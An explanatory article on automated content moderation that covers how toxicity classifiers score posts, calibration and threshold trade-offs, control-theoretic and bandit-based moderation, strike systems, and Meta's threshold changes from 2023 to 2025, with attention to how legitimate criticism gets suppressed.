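# Adaptive moderation intensity and the hidden costs of suppressing negative signals

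## How automated moderation scores and restricts posts

Content moderation is deciding which user posts an online platform will host, show and recommend. On large platforms, software makes many of these decisions. Operators can adjust its moderation intensity, which is how much it restricts posts at a given time. Higher intensity stops more abuse, but also more complaints, warnings and criticism that break no rules.

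The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report each restriction to a public register, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. In September 2026 it held about 3.8 billion reports from the previous six months, 43% of them about fully automated decisions. Most of the reports had little to do with opinion. Maynard's *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* found that Google Shopping files the large majority of all reports, almost entirely for delisted products. The figures therefore give an idea of how widely platforms use automation, but not of how much speech they hide.

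Platforms moderate partly because abuse silences people too. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the origin of Perspective API, a widely used tool for scoring comments, to a meeting between its developers at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. Jigsaw justified the project with a Pew Research Center survey in which 27% of American internet users said they had once decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed. This figure is self-reported and doesn't show how much moderation would have changed their minds, but it means that an unmoderated forum loses speech as well. Platforms also have legal and commercial motives. Germany has required them to remove clearly illegal content since 2017, and Jigsaw's former chief scientist told Rieder and Skop that a healthy internet is good for Google.

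### From score to action

A classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples how to sort new ones, gives each post a score. The operator picks a threshold, and the system acts on any post that scores above it.

The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a help page for a comment system that news sites use, describes a simple version of automated moderation. Perspective gives each comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. If the score is above the threshold, which is 0.8 by default, the system warns the reader and lets them rewrite the comment. The rewritten comment appears as normal if it scores below the threshold. Otherwise, the system withholds it and a human moderator decides. Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, advises against leaving out the human because machine learning models will always make some mistakes.

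The threshold is the easiest part to change. *FlexGuard* (2026) presents a moderation model that scores text from 0 to 100 and offers thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose enforcement. A lower threshold means stricter moderation because weaker evidence is enough to trigger it. A post with a score of 45 stays up under the loose setting and comes down under the other two.

Intensity also depends on what the system does once a post crosses the line. The European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical form for reports under the Digital Services Act, lists the options. Arranged roughly from mild to severe, they are:

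- a label on the post
- an age limit, or limits on how others can interact with it
- demotion, which means showing the post to fewer people while leaving it online
- disabling access to the post, or removing it
- suspending or terminating the account

Platforms can also cut off payments to the author, and add a warning before posting, as in the Coral system.

Demotion lets a platform act on posts that its own rules allow. *Do Not Recommend?* (Gillespie, 2022) describes how Facebook in 2018 and YouTube in 2019 announced that they would reduce the reach of "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking a rule but does not. A demoted YouTube video stays available to anyone who looks for it, but the site recommends it less. Mark Zuckerberg argued that a stricter rule would only shift the problem, because engagement rises as content approaches the line, wherever the line is. Gillespie is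 not convinced that people's tastes work this way. YouTube later reported that US watch time of borderline content from recommendations outside users' subscriptions had fallen by 70% on average. Outsiders can hardly check this figure, since YouTube also decides what counts as borderline. Hiding or demoting a user's posts without telling the user is called shadowbanning.

### What a score of 0.7 means

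The chance that a comment with a toxicity score of 0.7 is abusive can be far from 70%, as Perspective illustrates.

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. To build the training data, it had at least ten crowd workers rate each comment from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. The resulting score estimates how likely a reader is to perceive the comment as toxic. It does not measure severity, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers miss. It also does not measure whether the comment breaks a site's rules.

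The score can be inaccurate even as an estimate of readers' reactions. A score is *calibrated* if it matches the share of comments that are toxic, so about 70% of comments that score about 0.7 should be toxic. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, tested this on tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 British general election. They drew 1,000 tweets, 50 from each twentieth of Perspective's scale, and had five trained annotators judge them without seeing the scores. Tweets that scored about 0.7 had only a 20% chance of being toxic by majority vote.

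One of the five annotators found 12 toxic tweets in the sample and another found 103, so a different panel might have produced a different figure. But all five judged the tweets much less toxic than the scores implied. The scores were better at ranking tweets. A toxic tweet from the sample would outscore a non-toxic one about 90% of the time.

Part of the explanation lies in how Jigsaw scaled the scores. According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, it normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, which no real forum resembles. Suppose that a score of 0.7 were perfectly calibrated on such a mix. The odds that the comment is toxic would be 7 to 3. Now move the same classifier to a site where 2% of comments are toxic, so that the odds before scoring are 2 to 98 instead of even. By Bayes' rule the new odds are

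(7/3) × (2/98) = 1/21,

or a probability of about 4.5%. This is only an illustration, and it assumes that toxic comments on the site look like the toxic comments in the dataset. But it shows that the same score can mean very different things in different places.

Newer models have the problem too. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) audited a current commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, using 142,658 human-rated comments. When the model gave a comment a 0.97 probability of being toxic, on average only 49% of the human raters had called it toxic. The typical gap between the model's probabilities and the raters' answers was 0.33 on ordinary traffic. Refitting the scores to human answers reduced the gap to 0.13.

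A threshold of 0.7 has no fixed meaning until someone checks it against human judgments on the site where it will be used. Small changes in the threshold can also greatly change how many posts exceed it. In the British data, one candidate, Ivan Lewis, received ten tweets that scored above 0.7 but only two that scored above 0.8.

### Precision, recall and the price of a lower threshold

A moderation system produces a *false positive* when it restricts a post that breaks no rule, and a *false negative* when it fails to restrict one that does. *Precision* is the share of restricted posts that broke a rule, and *recall* is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system restricts. Lowering the threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, but it usually reduces precision.

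Lowering the threshold for flagging comments can catch more abuse but also wrongly flag many more harmless comments. Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 comments, of which 20,000 (2%) are abusive. A high threshold, which requires strong evidence, catches 60% of the abuse and wrongly flags 0.2% of the other comments. A lower threshold catches 90% of the abuse but wrongly flags 5% of the other comments.

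| Invented example | High threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments caught | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| Abusive comments missed | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Innocent comments restricted | 1,960 | 49,000 |
| Recall | 60% | 90% |
| Precision | 86% | 27% |

The lower threshold catches 6,000 more abusive comments and restricts 47,040 more innocent ones, or about eight for each extra abusive comment caught. Innocent comments outnumber abusive ones 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many mistakes.

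Overall accuracy does not show this, because a system that restricted nothing would classify 98% of the comments correctly, while one using the lower threshold classifies 95% correctly. Some kinds of violation occur at rates far below 2%. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports self-harm in 0.04% of a sample of user prompts at OpenAI, and hateful threats in 0.017%.

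Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake a system tends to make. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested several language models on the same items, half of them harmful. Google's Gemma-2-9B and OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini had similar accuracy, 83% and 85%. But Gemma wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini wrongly flagged 6% and missed 25%. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is also hard to predict from a balanced test like this one, because it depends on how common harmful posts are. About 93% of gpt-4.1-mini's flags were correct on the test, but with the same error rates on a site where 2% of posts are harmful, only about 21% would be.

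Where should the threshold be, then? Yadav gives a standard answer from decision theory. Let *p* be the probability that a post is abusive, C_fn the cost of leaving an abusive post up, and C_fp the cost of removing an innocent one. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of C_fn × *p*, and removing it has an expected cost of C_fp × (1 − *p*). Removal is cheaper when

*p* > C_fp / (C_fn + C_fp).

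If missing an abusive post is as bad as removing an innocent one, the threshold is 0.5. If it is eight times as bad, the threshold is 1/9, or about 0.11. In the invented example, about 11% of the comments that only the lower threshold restricts are abusive, so lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about eight times as bad as a wrongful restriction.

The formula requires calibrated probabilities, and raw scores are often not calibrated. It also requires someone to decide how much weight each mistake should get, and Yadav calls the right threshold a "contested value judgment". Giving every false positive the same weight is also a strong simplification, because it treats losing a bad joke the same as losing a safety warning.

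Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimates the precision of its enforcement by having reviewers label a sample of the posts it has acted on as violating its policies or not (*Precision*, 2025). For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, according to Social Media Today. It also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Users produced hundreds of billions of items that quarter, so this ceiling still allows for more than a hundred million wrongful removals. The precision figures depend on Meta's own reviewers applying its own rules, and they leave out abuse that its systems missed because the sample includes only posts Meta acted on.

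### Abuse and legitimate criticism

A negative signal is any message of disapproval, such as a complaint, a warning, a bad review or a hostile reply. Some are abusive, but many are not. *Legitimate criticism* is a negative signal that breaks no rule and contains information its target or the public could use.

In an invented set of comments about a phone charger, "It overheated and burned my desk, don't buy it" is legitimate criticism. "Rubbish" breaks no rule but is hard to act on. A threat against the seller's family is abuse. The hard case is a comment that calls the staff "lying morons" and then explains exactly how the charger caught fire. If the site bans insults, removing this comment is correct and counts in favour of the system's precision, but it also removes the information about the fire.

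A toxicity score estimates how rude a text will seem, not whether it is true or useful, so it cannot settle such cases. Perspective also scores text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. Written rules can make finer distinctions. For instance, the categories that Markov and colleagues used to train OpenAI's classifier exempt a hateful statement if someone quotes it to comment on it, though a classifier still has to detect when the exemption applies.

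However, false positives can include jokes, song lyrics and friendly swearing as well as criticism. Precision alone doesn't show how many of the 49,000 innocent comments in the example above were warnings about a charger.

When a system hides such a warning, the customer may write more mildly next time, move to another site, or stop posting. The manufacturer gets one fewer report of a dangerous fault, and other buyers do not see the warning. If a company later trains a model on the moderated record, the warning will be missing from the data or included as an example of abuse.

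## Adjusting moderation strength by feedback

In *closed-loop moderation*, software measures the state of the platform and adjusts its own strictness in response, much as a thermostat turns up the heating in a cold room. A fixed threshold, by contrast, stays the same whether abuse is rising or falling. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general version of closed-loop moderation and tests it in a simulation. Its mathematics comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping a changing system near a desired condition.

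### Targets and penalties

The moderator, which can be software, people or both, measures the platform and compares the result with its targets. It then picks an action for each post. Users react, outside events also affect the platform, and the moderator measures again.

The measurements make up the platform's *state*. In the simulation, the state has three parts: the total harmfulness of the posts at that moment, the number of posts (activity), and the reactions they receive (engagement). Each part has a target, or *reference value*. Tessa and colleagues set the activity and engagement targets at their average levels without moderation. They set the harm target much lower than its unmoderated level, at the equivalent of 0.3 per post on a scale from 0 to 1.

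A *loss* measures how far the platform is from its targets. For each part of the state, let *s* be the measured value, *r* the target and *w* a weight for its importance. The loss is the sum of

*w* × ((*s* − *r*) / *r*)²

over the three parts. If all weights are 1, harm is 20% above its target, and activity and engagement are each 10% below theirs, the loss is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06. Squaring makes large deviations disproportionately expensive, so a 20% deviation costs four times as much as a 10% one. As written, the formula also penalises harm that falls below its target. The simulation seems to have ignored that case, since strategies that wiped out most activity still had a harm loss of zero.

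The moderator can choose among five actions, each proportionate to a certain range of harmfulness. Their effects are averages based on earlier studies of real platforms.

| Action | Proportionate range | Effect on the post | Later effect on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.2 | None | None |
| Warning | 0.2 to 0.4 | None | 10% less harmful |
| Demotion | 0.4 to 0.6 | Counts 75% less | None |
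| Removal | 0.6 to 0.8 | Disappears | 20% less harmful, 20% less active |
| Ban | 0.8 to 1 | Disappears | Never posts again |

An action incurs a *proportionality penalty* when the post's harmfulness falls outside the action's range. The penalty equals the squared distance from the post's harmfulness to the nearest end of that range. Banning someone for a post with a harmfulness of 0.5 incurs a penalty of (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09, while demoting the post incurs none. A moderator can still choose a disproportionate action if it reduces the rest of the loss by more than the penalty.

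The last component is the *lookahead horizon*, the number of future steps the moderator considers. Banning a prolific user reduces harm immediately, but it also removes everything the user would have posted later. A moderator that considers only the present step misses most of that loss.

### From a moving threshold to a full controller

The simplest closed loop in the simulation is *adaptive removal*, which moves a single threshold according to a single target:

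threshold = 0.7 − 0.2 × (harm − target) / target

A threshold of 0.7 falls to 0.6 if harm is 50% above its target and rises to 0.8 if harm is 50% below it. This automates what Meta did by hand when it lowered its thresholds after the October 2023 attack on Israel.

*Model predictive control* (MPC) uses all five actions and all three targets. In its standard form, a controller predicts the results of many possible sequences of actions over the horizon and finds the sequence with the lowest total loss. It carries out only the first step of that sequence, then measures the platform and plans again. Tessa and colleagues used a cheaper approximation. Their MPC moderator goes through the posts from most to least harmful and gives each possible action a score:

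score = loss now + predicted loss at the next step + 50 × lasting cost per step

The lasting cost is the activity and engagement the platform can expect to lose from the author in each later step, over a horizon of 50 steps. The moderator takes the action with the lowest score.

A *PID controller* (proportional-integral-derivative) is a standard tool for regulating machines. At each step *t*, it calculates how much correction the whole platform needs from the current loss *e*(*t*):

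correction = *e*(*t*) + [*e*(1) + … + *e*(*t*)] + [*e*(*t*) − *e*(*t* − 1)]

The running sum increases the correction when a problem persists, and the final difference increases it when the problem is getting worse. Tessa and colleagues weighted all three terms equally and treated a negative correction as zero. For each post, the moderator uses the same predictions as the MPC moderator to pick the action whose predicted benefit is closest to the correction still needed, then subtracts that benefit before moving to the next post. The running sum never shrinks because a squared loss is never negative, whereas in an ordinary PID controller errors above and below the target can cancel out.

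### How the strategies performed

Tessa and colleagues simulated 10,000 users over 100 time steps and repeated each experiment ten times. Within a run, every moderator started with the same users and random draws. Besides adaptive removal, MPC and PID, they tested no moderation, removal at a fixed threshold of 0.7, and a "proportional" strategy that matches the action to each post's harmfulness without considering the state of the platform.

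In one scenario, users' underlying behaviour stayed stable. In the other, their tendency to post harmful content rose to a peak about halfway through and then subsided, as it might around a contentious election. The losses below exclude the proportionality penalty.

| Strategy | Loss, stable platform | Loss, surge of harm |
|---|---|---|
| No moderation | 0.462 | 1.324 |
| Fixed removal | 0.645 | 1.263 |
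| Adaptive removal | 0.589 | 1.267 |
| Proportional | 0.315 | 1.241 |
| MPC | 0.080 | 0.908 |
| PID | 0.061 | 0.649 |

Adaptive removal, which adjusts one threshold to meet one harm target, barely improved on fixed removal. Its loss was about 9% lower on the stable platform and slightly higher in the surge. On the stable platform, both did worse than no moderation. The proportional strategy uses no feedback, but its wider choice of actions gave it roughly half the loss of fixed removal.

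Both removal strategies met the harm target completely but reduced participation. Fixed removal had an activity loss of 0.340, which corresponds to a shortfall of about 58%, and adaptive removal had a shortfall of about 56%. The adaptive threshold responds only to harm, so it doesn't change when activity collapses.

MPC and PID did better while intervening more often than fixed removal. MPC acted on about 72,000 posts per run and PID on about 56,000, compared with 41,000 for fixed removal, but both favoured milder actions than the proportional strategy. MPC never banned anyone, and PID did so only briefly at the start. PID also left harm about 8% above its target and lost less activity and engagement as a result.

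In the surge, most strategies suppressed the harm but largely failed to restore activity and engagement afterwards. The proportional strategy used bans more often as more posts entered the highest range. Its activity loss of 0.622 corresponds to a shortfall of about 79%. PID recovered better, but its shortfall was still about 55% and its results varied more between runs.

The failure to recover is partly built into the simulation. No new users arrive, and every effect on a user is permanent, so someone who posts 20% less after a removal at step 50 is still posting less at step 100. On a real site, some people would return to their old habits and others would join. But the difficulty is real, because raising the threshold again after a crisis doesn't bring back the people who left while it was low.

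The comparison also favours MPC and PID. Tessa and colleagues judged all six strategies by a loss that only these two try to minimise, and gave MPC and PID the true probabilities of each action's effects. The simulated platform is also unusually harmful. A loss of 0.462 without moderation means that harm was about 68% above target, so the average post had a harmfulness of about 0.5. The results illustrate how feedback can work when the moderator has a good model of its users, but they are a poor guide to how much a real platform would gain.

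### Misread posts and missing costs

Tessa and colleagues assumed that the effects of actions are independent, additive and permanent. Under these assumptions, a user's fifth warning works as well as the first, and a removal has the same average effect whether or not the author thinks it was fair. Responses vary at random around fixed averages, and an action occasionally backfires.

In the model, demoting a post does not affect its author's later behaviour. Demotion therefore reduces harm with little loss to the platform, which gives up most of one post's reach but none of the author's future activity. If people post less when they notice that nobody is replying, the model underestimates this loss. The method does not depend on the goal, so a platform could also use the same mathematics to choose demotions that shift public opinion.

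The simulation leaves out scoring errors, the omission that matters most for legitimate criticism. Tessa and colleagues modelled their harmfulness scores on the output of tools such as Perspective but treated the score as the harm itself, so the simulation has no false positives. Vidgen and colleagues found that many high scores on real tweets were false alarms.

Suppose a customer posts a comment that calls a company's staff "lying morons" and explains how its charger caught fire. If the comment scores 0.7, removing it reduces measured harm by 0.7 and incurs no proportionality penalty, whereas leaving it alone incurs a penalty of (0.7 − 0.2)² = 0.25. The model counts the removal as one lost post and some lost engagement, as it would for a joke that drew the same reactions. The targets for activity and engagement give criticism some protection because they discourage heavy moderation in general,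 but the loss has no term for the company that didn't learn of the fault or the customers who bought the charger.

The framework could handle a target for this, because the state can include anything the platform can measure. Tessa and colleagues also sketched, but did not test, three other extensions: a limited budget for moderation, delays before an action takes effect, and a moderator that must learn the effects of its actions.

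Their sensitivity tests covered only MPC and PID on the stable platform. An average harmfulness target of 0.1 was too strict for either to maintain without large losses, but the higher targets they tried made little difference. Lookahead greatly improved MPC, which relied heavily on early bans without it, and most of the improvement came within a horizon of 15 steps. PID did about as well with no lookahead. None of the tests added errors to the harmfulness scores or let the effects of moderation fade.

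### Feedback in a working system

Meta has used closed-loop enforcement on real accounts, though against *scraping*, the bulk copying of users' information by software, and not against speech. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. For each suspicious account, it predicts how much scraping and inconvenience would follow from each available action, such as logging the account out, showing a CAPTCHA or disabling the account. It picks the action with the best weighted result, with some randomness so that it keeps learning. A separate controller adjusts the weights to keep the total inconvenience to users within a set limit.

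In 2023 experiments with about half a million accounts in each group, the system reduced scraping by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook compared with hand-written rules. Wilson and colleagues attribute the difference between the platforms mainly to the rules the system replaced. Instagram's rules either disabled an account or did nothing, while Facebook's were more refined. Wilson and colleagues also argue that adding more types of action can achieve combinations of low abuse and low burden on users that adjusting a single threshold cannot. This argument is consistent with the simulation's results.

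The system measured harm to users by how many days they were active and how many days they filed a bug report. Engineers noticed signs of excessive enforcement on Instagram's mobile website that these measures had not captured, so they added activity there as a separate measure. Active days on the mobile site then rose by 68%, and scraping fell by 12%. These figures compare the weeks before and after the change, without a control group, so other changes may have contributed.

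A platform could in principle add hidden criticism as a cost in the same way, but it would be much harder to count than website use, which server logs record, because someone has to read a complaint to judge whether it was legitimate.

### Learning from human reviewers

A platform that doesn't know the effects of its choices in advance can try to learn them with a *bandit algorithm*. Such an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and receives only the result of the option it chose, like a gambler playing several slot machines. It has to divide its choices between options that have worked well and options it has little data on.

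*Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta used a bandit algorithm to decide which posts its roughly 15,000 reviewers should see first. Meta has many risk models for different kinds of violation, and a score of 0.8 from one may be a much stronger warning than 0.8 from another. Which model is most reliable also changes as people find new ways to evade detection.

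The algorithm rescales the scores every five minutes using reviewers' recent decisions. For each model and each band of scores, it calculates a multiplier

β = Σ(score × severity) / Σ(score²),

where severity is the reviewer's verdict, with 0 for a post that breaks no rule. It then adds a bonus *u*, which is larger when reviewers have seen few posts of that kind, and multiplies the score by β + *u*. If several models flag a post, the highest result counts. Older decisions gradually lose influence.

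Suppose an established model has a multiplier of 0.9 and almost no bonus, so its score of 0.8 becomes 0.72. A new model has a multiplier of 0.3 but a bonus of 0.7, so its score of 0.8 doesn't change. All else being equal, the post flagged by the new model goes to a reviewer first. If the new model proves unreliable, its bonus shrinks as the verdicts come in, and its posts move down the queue.

The bandit therefore recalibrates scores and changes the order of human review, but it does not set the threshold for automatic removal. It still affects which posts are removed, because reviewers can't reach everything in the queue.

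In an August 2021 test covering about 2.1 million reviews, the algorithm increased Meta's "integrity value" by 13% over the previous system (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%). Avadhanula and colleagues estimated that the previous system would have needed about 780,000 more hours of review a year to match it. Integrity value is roughly the severity of a violation multiplied by the views it would have received. Posts judged harmless add nothing to it, and nothing is subtracted for wrongful removals, so a popular complaint that a reviewer mistakes for harassment counts as a gain.

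#### When the review queue is full

Platforms have too few human reviewers to check every post. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite figures of 60 billion Facebook posts a month, or about four million for each reviewer. Platforms often use software with two fixed thresholds, which removes posts that score above the upper one, leaves up those below the lower one, and sends the rest to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng argue that fixed thresholds waste reviewer capacity in quiet periods and create long delays in busy ones.

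Their alternative compares the expected loss from an automatic decision with the length of the review queue. If one type of post is harmful half the time and another 95% of the time, software that makes the best available choice will be wrong on 50% of the first type and 5% of the second. If each mistake causes a loss of 1 per hour and a post attracts attention for ten hours, the expected losses are 5 and 0.5. In the simplest version of the rule, a post goes to a reviewer if its expected loss exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. With three posts waiting in each queue, only the uncertain post goes to a reviewer. With six waiting in each, software decides both.

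Such a system relies more on automatic decisions during a rush, even if nobody changes the rules or the removal threshold. The posts that lose human review include the most doubtful ones, and angry but legitimate criticism is likely to be among them.

Lykouris and Weng also criticise the approach of Avadhanula and colleagues for ignoring how a review can inform later decisions. Their own algorithm reserves one place in the queue for a post whose main value is the information it provides. They support their design with mathematical guarantees and simulations, not a trial on a platform.

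Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derived a similar rule for language models that can pass questions to human experts. A question should go to an expert if the model's chance of being right is below

1 − *M* / *c*,

where *c* is the cost of a wrong answer and *M* is the total cost of adding a question to the queue, including later delays. If *c* is 10 and *M* is 1, the model passes on any answer with less than a 90% chance of being right. If congestion raises *M* to 4, the cutoff falls to 60%.

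The system has to estimate that chance from the experts' answers, so it learns nothing from questions it doesn't send them. If a few lucky results make the model look reliable on one kind of question, the system stops asking experts about those questions and never gets the evidence that would correct its estimate. To avoid this, Saketos and colleagues use a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough expert answers have arrived. They tested the method on mathematical and medical questions, so its value for moderation is still unknown. Moderation has the same problem, though, because a platform usually has no human label for a post that nobody reviewed.

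### Strikes and repeat offenders

Platforms also apply feedback to individual users. Under a strike system, the penalty for a violation depends on how many violations the user has already committed. Meta's *Restricting accounts* sets out the following steps for most violations on Facebook:

| Strikes | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Warning |
| 2 to 6 | Temporary loss of some features, such as posting in groups |
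| 7 | No posting or commenting for one day |
| 8 | Three days |
| 9 | Seven days |
| 10 or more | 30 days |

Severe violations can lead to longer restrictions from the first strike, and Meta may disable an account that keeps breaking the rules. If Meta reverses a decision, it removes the strike. Meta's published rules are not entirely consistent. *Disabling accounts*, updated in July 2025, mentions 30-day restrictions or account removal after five strikes, but the list above reserves 30-day restrictions for users with at least ten.

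YouTube escalates its penalties in fewer steps. After an initial warning, the first strike blocks a channel from posting for one week, and a second within 90 days blocks it for two weeks. YouTube removes the channel after a third strike in the same 90 days. Users can take a short training course so that the warning expires.

The argument for escalating penalties is that people break rules for different reasons. Moderation professionals interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said that uniform penalties are too harsh for well-meaning users and too lenient for persistent offenders. Escalating penalties give users a chance to change, and those who continue reveal something about their intentions. Meta gave a similar reason for delaying its heavier penalties until the seventh strike. According to Silicon Republic, the company's analysis suggested that most people respond well to a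 warning and an explanation.

YouTube's 2019 blog post *Making our strikes system clear and consistent* reported that 94% of users who receive a first strike never get a second, and presented this as proof that the system works. The figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group. It includes people who would not have broken the rules again anyway, and people who stopped posting or became more cautious about what they criticise.

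Escalation also treats each strike as evidence about the user, but some strikes result from classifier errors. At the error rates in the invented example with a million comments, someone who writes 1,000 harmless comments a year could expect two wrongful flags at the high threshold and 50 at the lower one. Not every flag leads to a strike, but if a fifth of the 50 did, this person would reach the top of Facebook's penalty ladder without breaking a rule. The errors may also repeatedly affect the same people, such as those who swear a lot or write about abuse.

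Strikes can prolong the effects of a temporary threshold change. Meta's strikes expire after a year. If a platform lowers its threshold for two weeks during a crisis, a wrongful strike from those weeks can make the user's next penalty harsher months later, unless an appeal removes it.

*Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, a 2026 decision by the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, describes failures in both directions. The case concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but the restrictions only prevented it from broadcasting live. The longer posting bans on Facebook's penalty ladder don't apply to Instagram. The account still had too few strikes for automatic removal when it posted two images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta disabled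 it only after the journalist complained to employees she knew.

The Board agreed with the ban but criticised the delay. It also received more than 750 public comments, mostly from users who said that Meta had disabled their accounts by mistake or without a reason they could understand. These people chose to write in, so their comments cannot show how common wrongful bans are. For the most serious violations, the Board found that Meta had no option between permanently banning an account and leaving it to the strike system, and suggested that a long temporary suspension would sometimes be fairer.

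## Threshold changes at Meta, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, Meta's managers changed the thresholds of its filters by hand. They made the filters stricter in part of the Middle East during a war because the filters were missing too much abuse, and later loosened them more generally because they were removing too many harmless posts.

### Stricter filters after October 7

Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a five- to tenfold increase in hateful comments on Instagram in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. Meta had required 80% certainty that a comment broke the rules before its software hid it, and cut this threshold to 40% in the region. The change had the desired effect in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but violent comments kept coming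 from the Palestinian territories, so Meta lowered the threshold there to 25%.

A Meta spokesperson said that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules, and that the company needed a lower threshold there to get the same results as elsewhere. Meta had publicly promised to apply its rules equally around the world, and Muslim employees objected in an internal forum. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023), the original Wall Street Journal story, quotes one employee's complaint that Meta's words and actions seemed "completely opposed".

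Meta was trying to leave a similar amount of abuse visible in each place, but its public promise suggests that the same comment should get the same treatment everywhere. Under the new thresholds, a comment that the software was 30% certain was abusive would stay visible if it came from Tel Aviv and disappear if it came from Ramallah.

The numbers also imply a large change in how Meta weighed its mistakes. If the percentages were calibrated, then by Yadav's formula a threshold of 80% makes sense when hiding an innocent comment is four times as bad as leaving an abusive one up, and a threshold of 25% when leaving the abusive comment up is three times as bad as hiding the innocent one. At the 25% threshold, three out of four comments just above the line would be innocent.

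The percentages may not have been very reliable. Schechner and his colleagues reported that Meta's tools struggled with the Palestinian dialect of Arabic and in some cases lacked enough Hebrew data to work well. A lower threshold partly corrects for a classifier that scores abuse in a dialect too low, but it makes the problem worse if the classifier mistakes ordinary phrases for abuse. Determining which effect was larger would require a count of the innocent comments that Meta hid.

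### The Al-Shifa Hospital video

Meta also lowered the thresholds of its violent and graphic content classifier for posts from Israel and Gaza in every language. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision describes this change and a removal made while the lower thresholds were in force.

In the second week of November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video showing injured and lifeless people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza City. The caption blamed the Israeli army and tagged news and human rights organisations. Meta's software removed the video for breaking its rules on graphic content, which prohibit showing internal organs outside a medical setting. The user appealed, and Meta's systems automatically rejected the appeal because the classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the post broke the rules.

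After the Board selected the case, Meta reversed its decision and restored the video behind a warning screen. Meta said it couldn't tell whether the video showed internal organs, but that even if it did, it should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user had posted it to raise awareness.

The lower threshold may not have caused this removal, since the classifiers flagged the post with high confidence and might have removed it under the old threshold too. The automatic appeal relied on the classifiers' own confidence, so it was unlikely to catch errors they made with high confidence. Meta's rules made such errors more likely. The policy's stated purpose allowed graphic images that condemn or draw attention to abuses, but the rule on internal organs had no matching exception, and the Board found that the automated systems did not seem to be set up to apply one.

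The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary and proportionate restrictions, but not that safety concerns justified removing graphic posts that condemn possible war crimes. It noted that people in a war zone may need this information to stay safe. It also distinguished Gaza in November from the days after October 7, when terrorists were broadcasting their atrocities on social media. Journalists had limited access to Gaza, so videos by ordinary people were an important source of news. Meta had described its lower thresholds as temporary, but by December 11, 2023, it had not restored the old ones.

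The Board also objected to Meta demoting the restored video by excluding it from the recommendations that Instagram shows to adults. The Board thought the warning screen was enough, since it lets adults choose whether to look. Fewer people get that choice when the video is excluded from recommendations. The Board found the exclusion disproportionate for posts that report on or condemn matters of such high public interest.

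When Meta's reviewers found that a video broke certain rules, software automatically removed matching copies. To limit the lasting effects of its stricter enforcement, Meta withheld the strikes that would normally follow these removals. This protected people from losing their accounts over repeated errors, but the Board noted that it did not keep the posts themselves online.

Five Board members made this expedited decision without public comments or outside consultation. The Board considered the case representative of the appeals it was receiving from the region, but appeals cannot show what share of all removals were wrong.

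### The reversal of January 2025

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced a change in the other direction. Meta's filters would need "much higher confidence" before removing a post, he said in remarks quoted by Truth on the Market (2025), a law and economics blog. He acknowledged that, as a trade-off, the filters would catch less bad content.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company was removing millions of posts a day in December 2024. Meta estimated that one or two in every ten of these removals were mistakes. The estimate excluded large-scale spam attacks.

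Meta switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes and worked on improving them. It gave other classifiers more information, raised thresholds, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. For less severe violations, it began to rely more on users to report posts. This shifts some of the work to the targets of abuse, who must see it before they can report it. However, Meta continued to proactively hide bullying from teenagers.

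Meta then said that it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the US reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis. By the third quarter, Meta was reporting a reduction of more than 90% worldwide, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*.

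A platform can make fewer wrongful removals by removing less. If 15% of removals are wrong and the platform halves its removals while the error rate stays the same, it also halves its wrongful removals. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, argued that reduced enforcement explained part of Meta's improvement, and Social Media Today made the same point.

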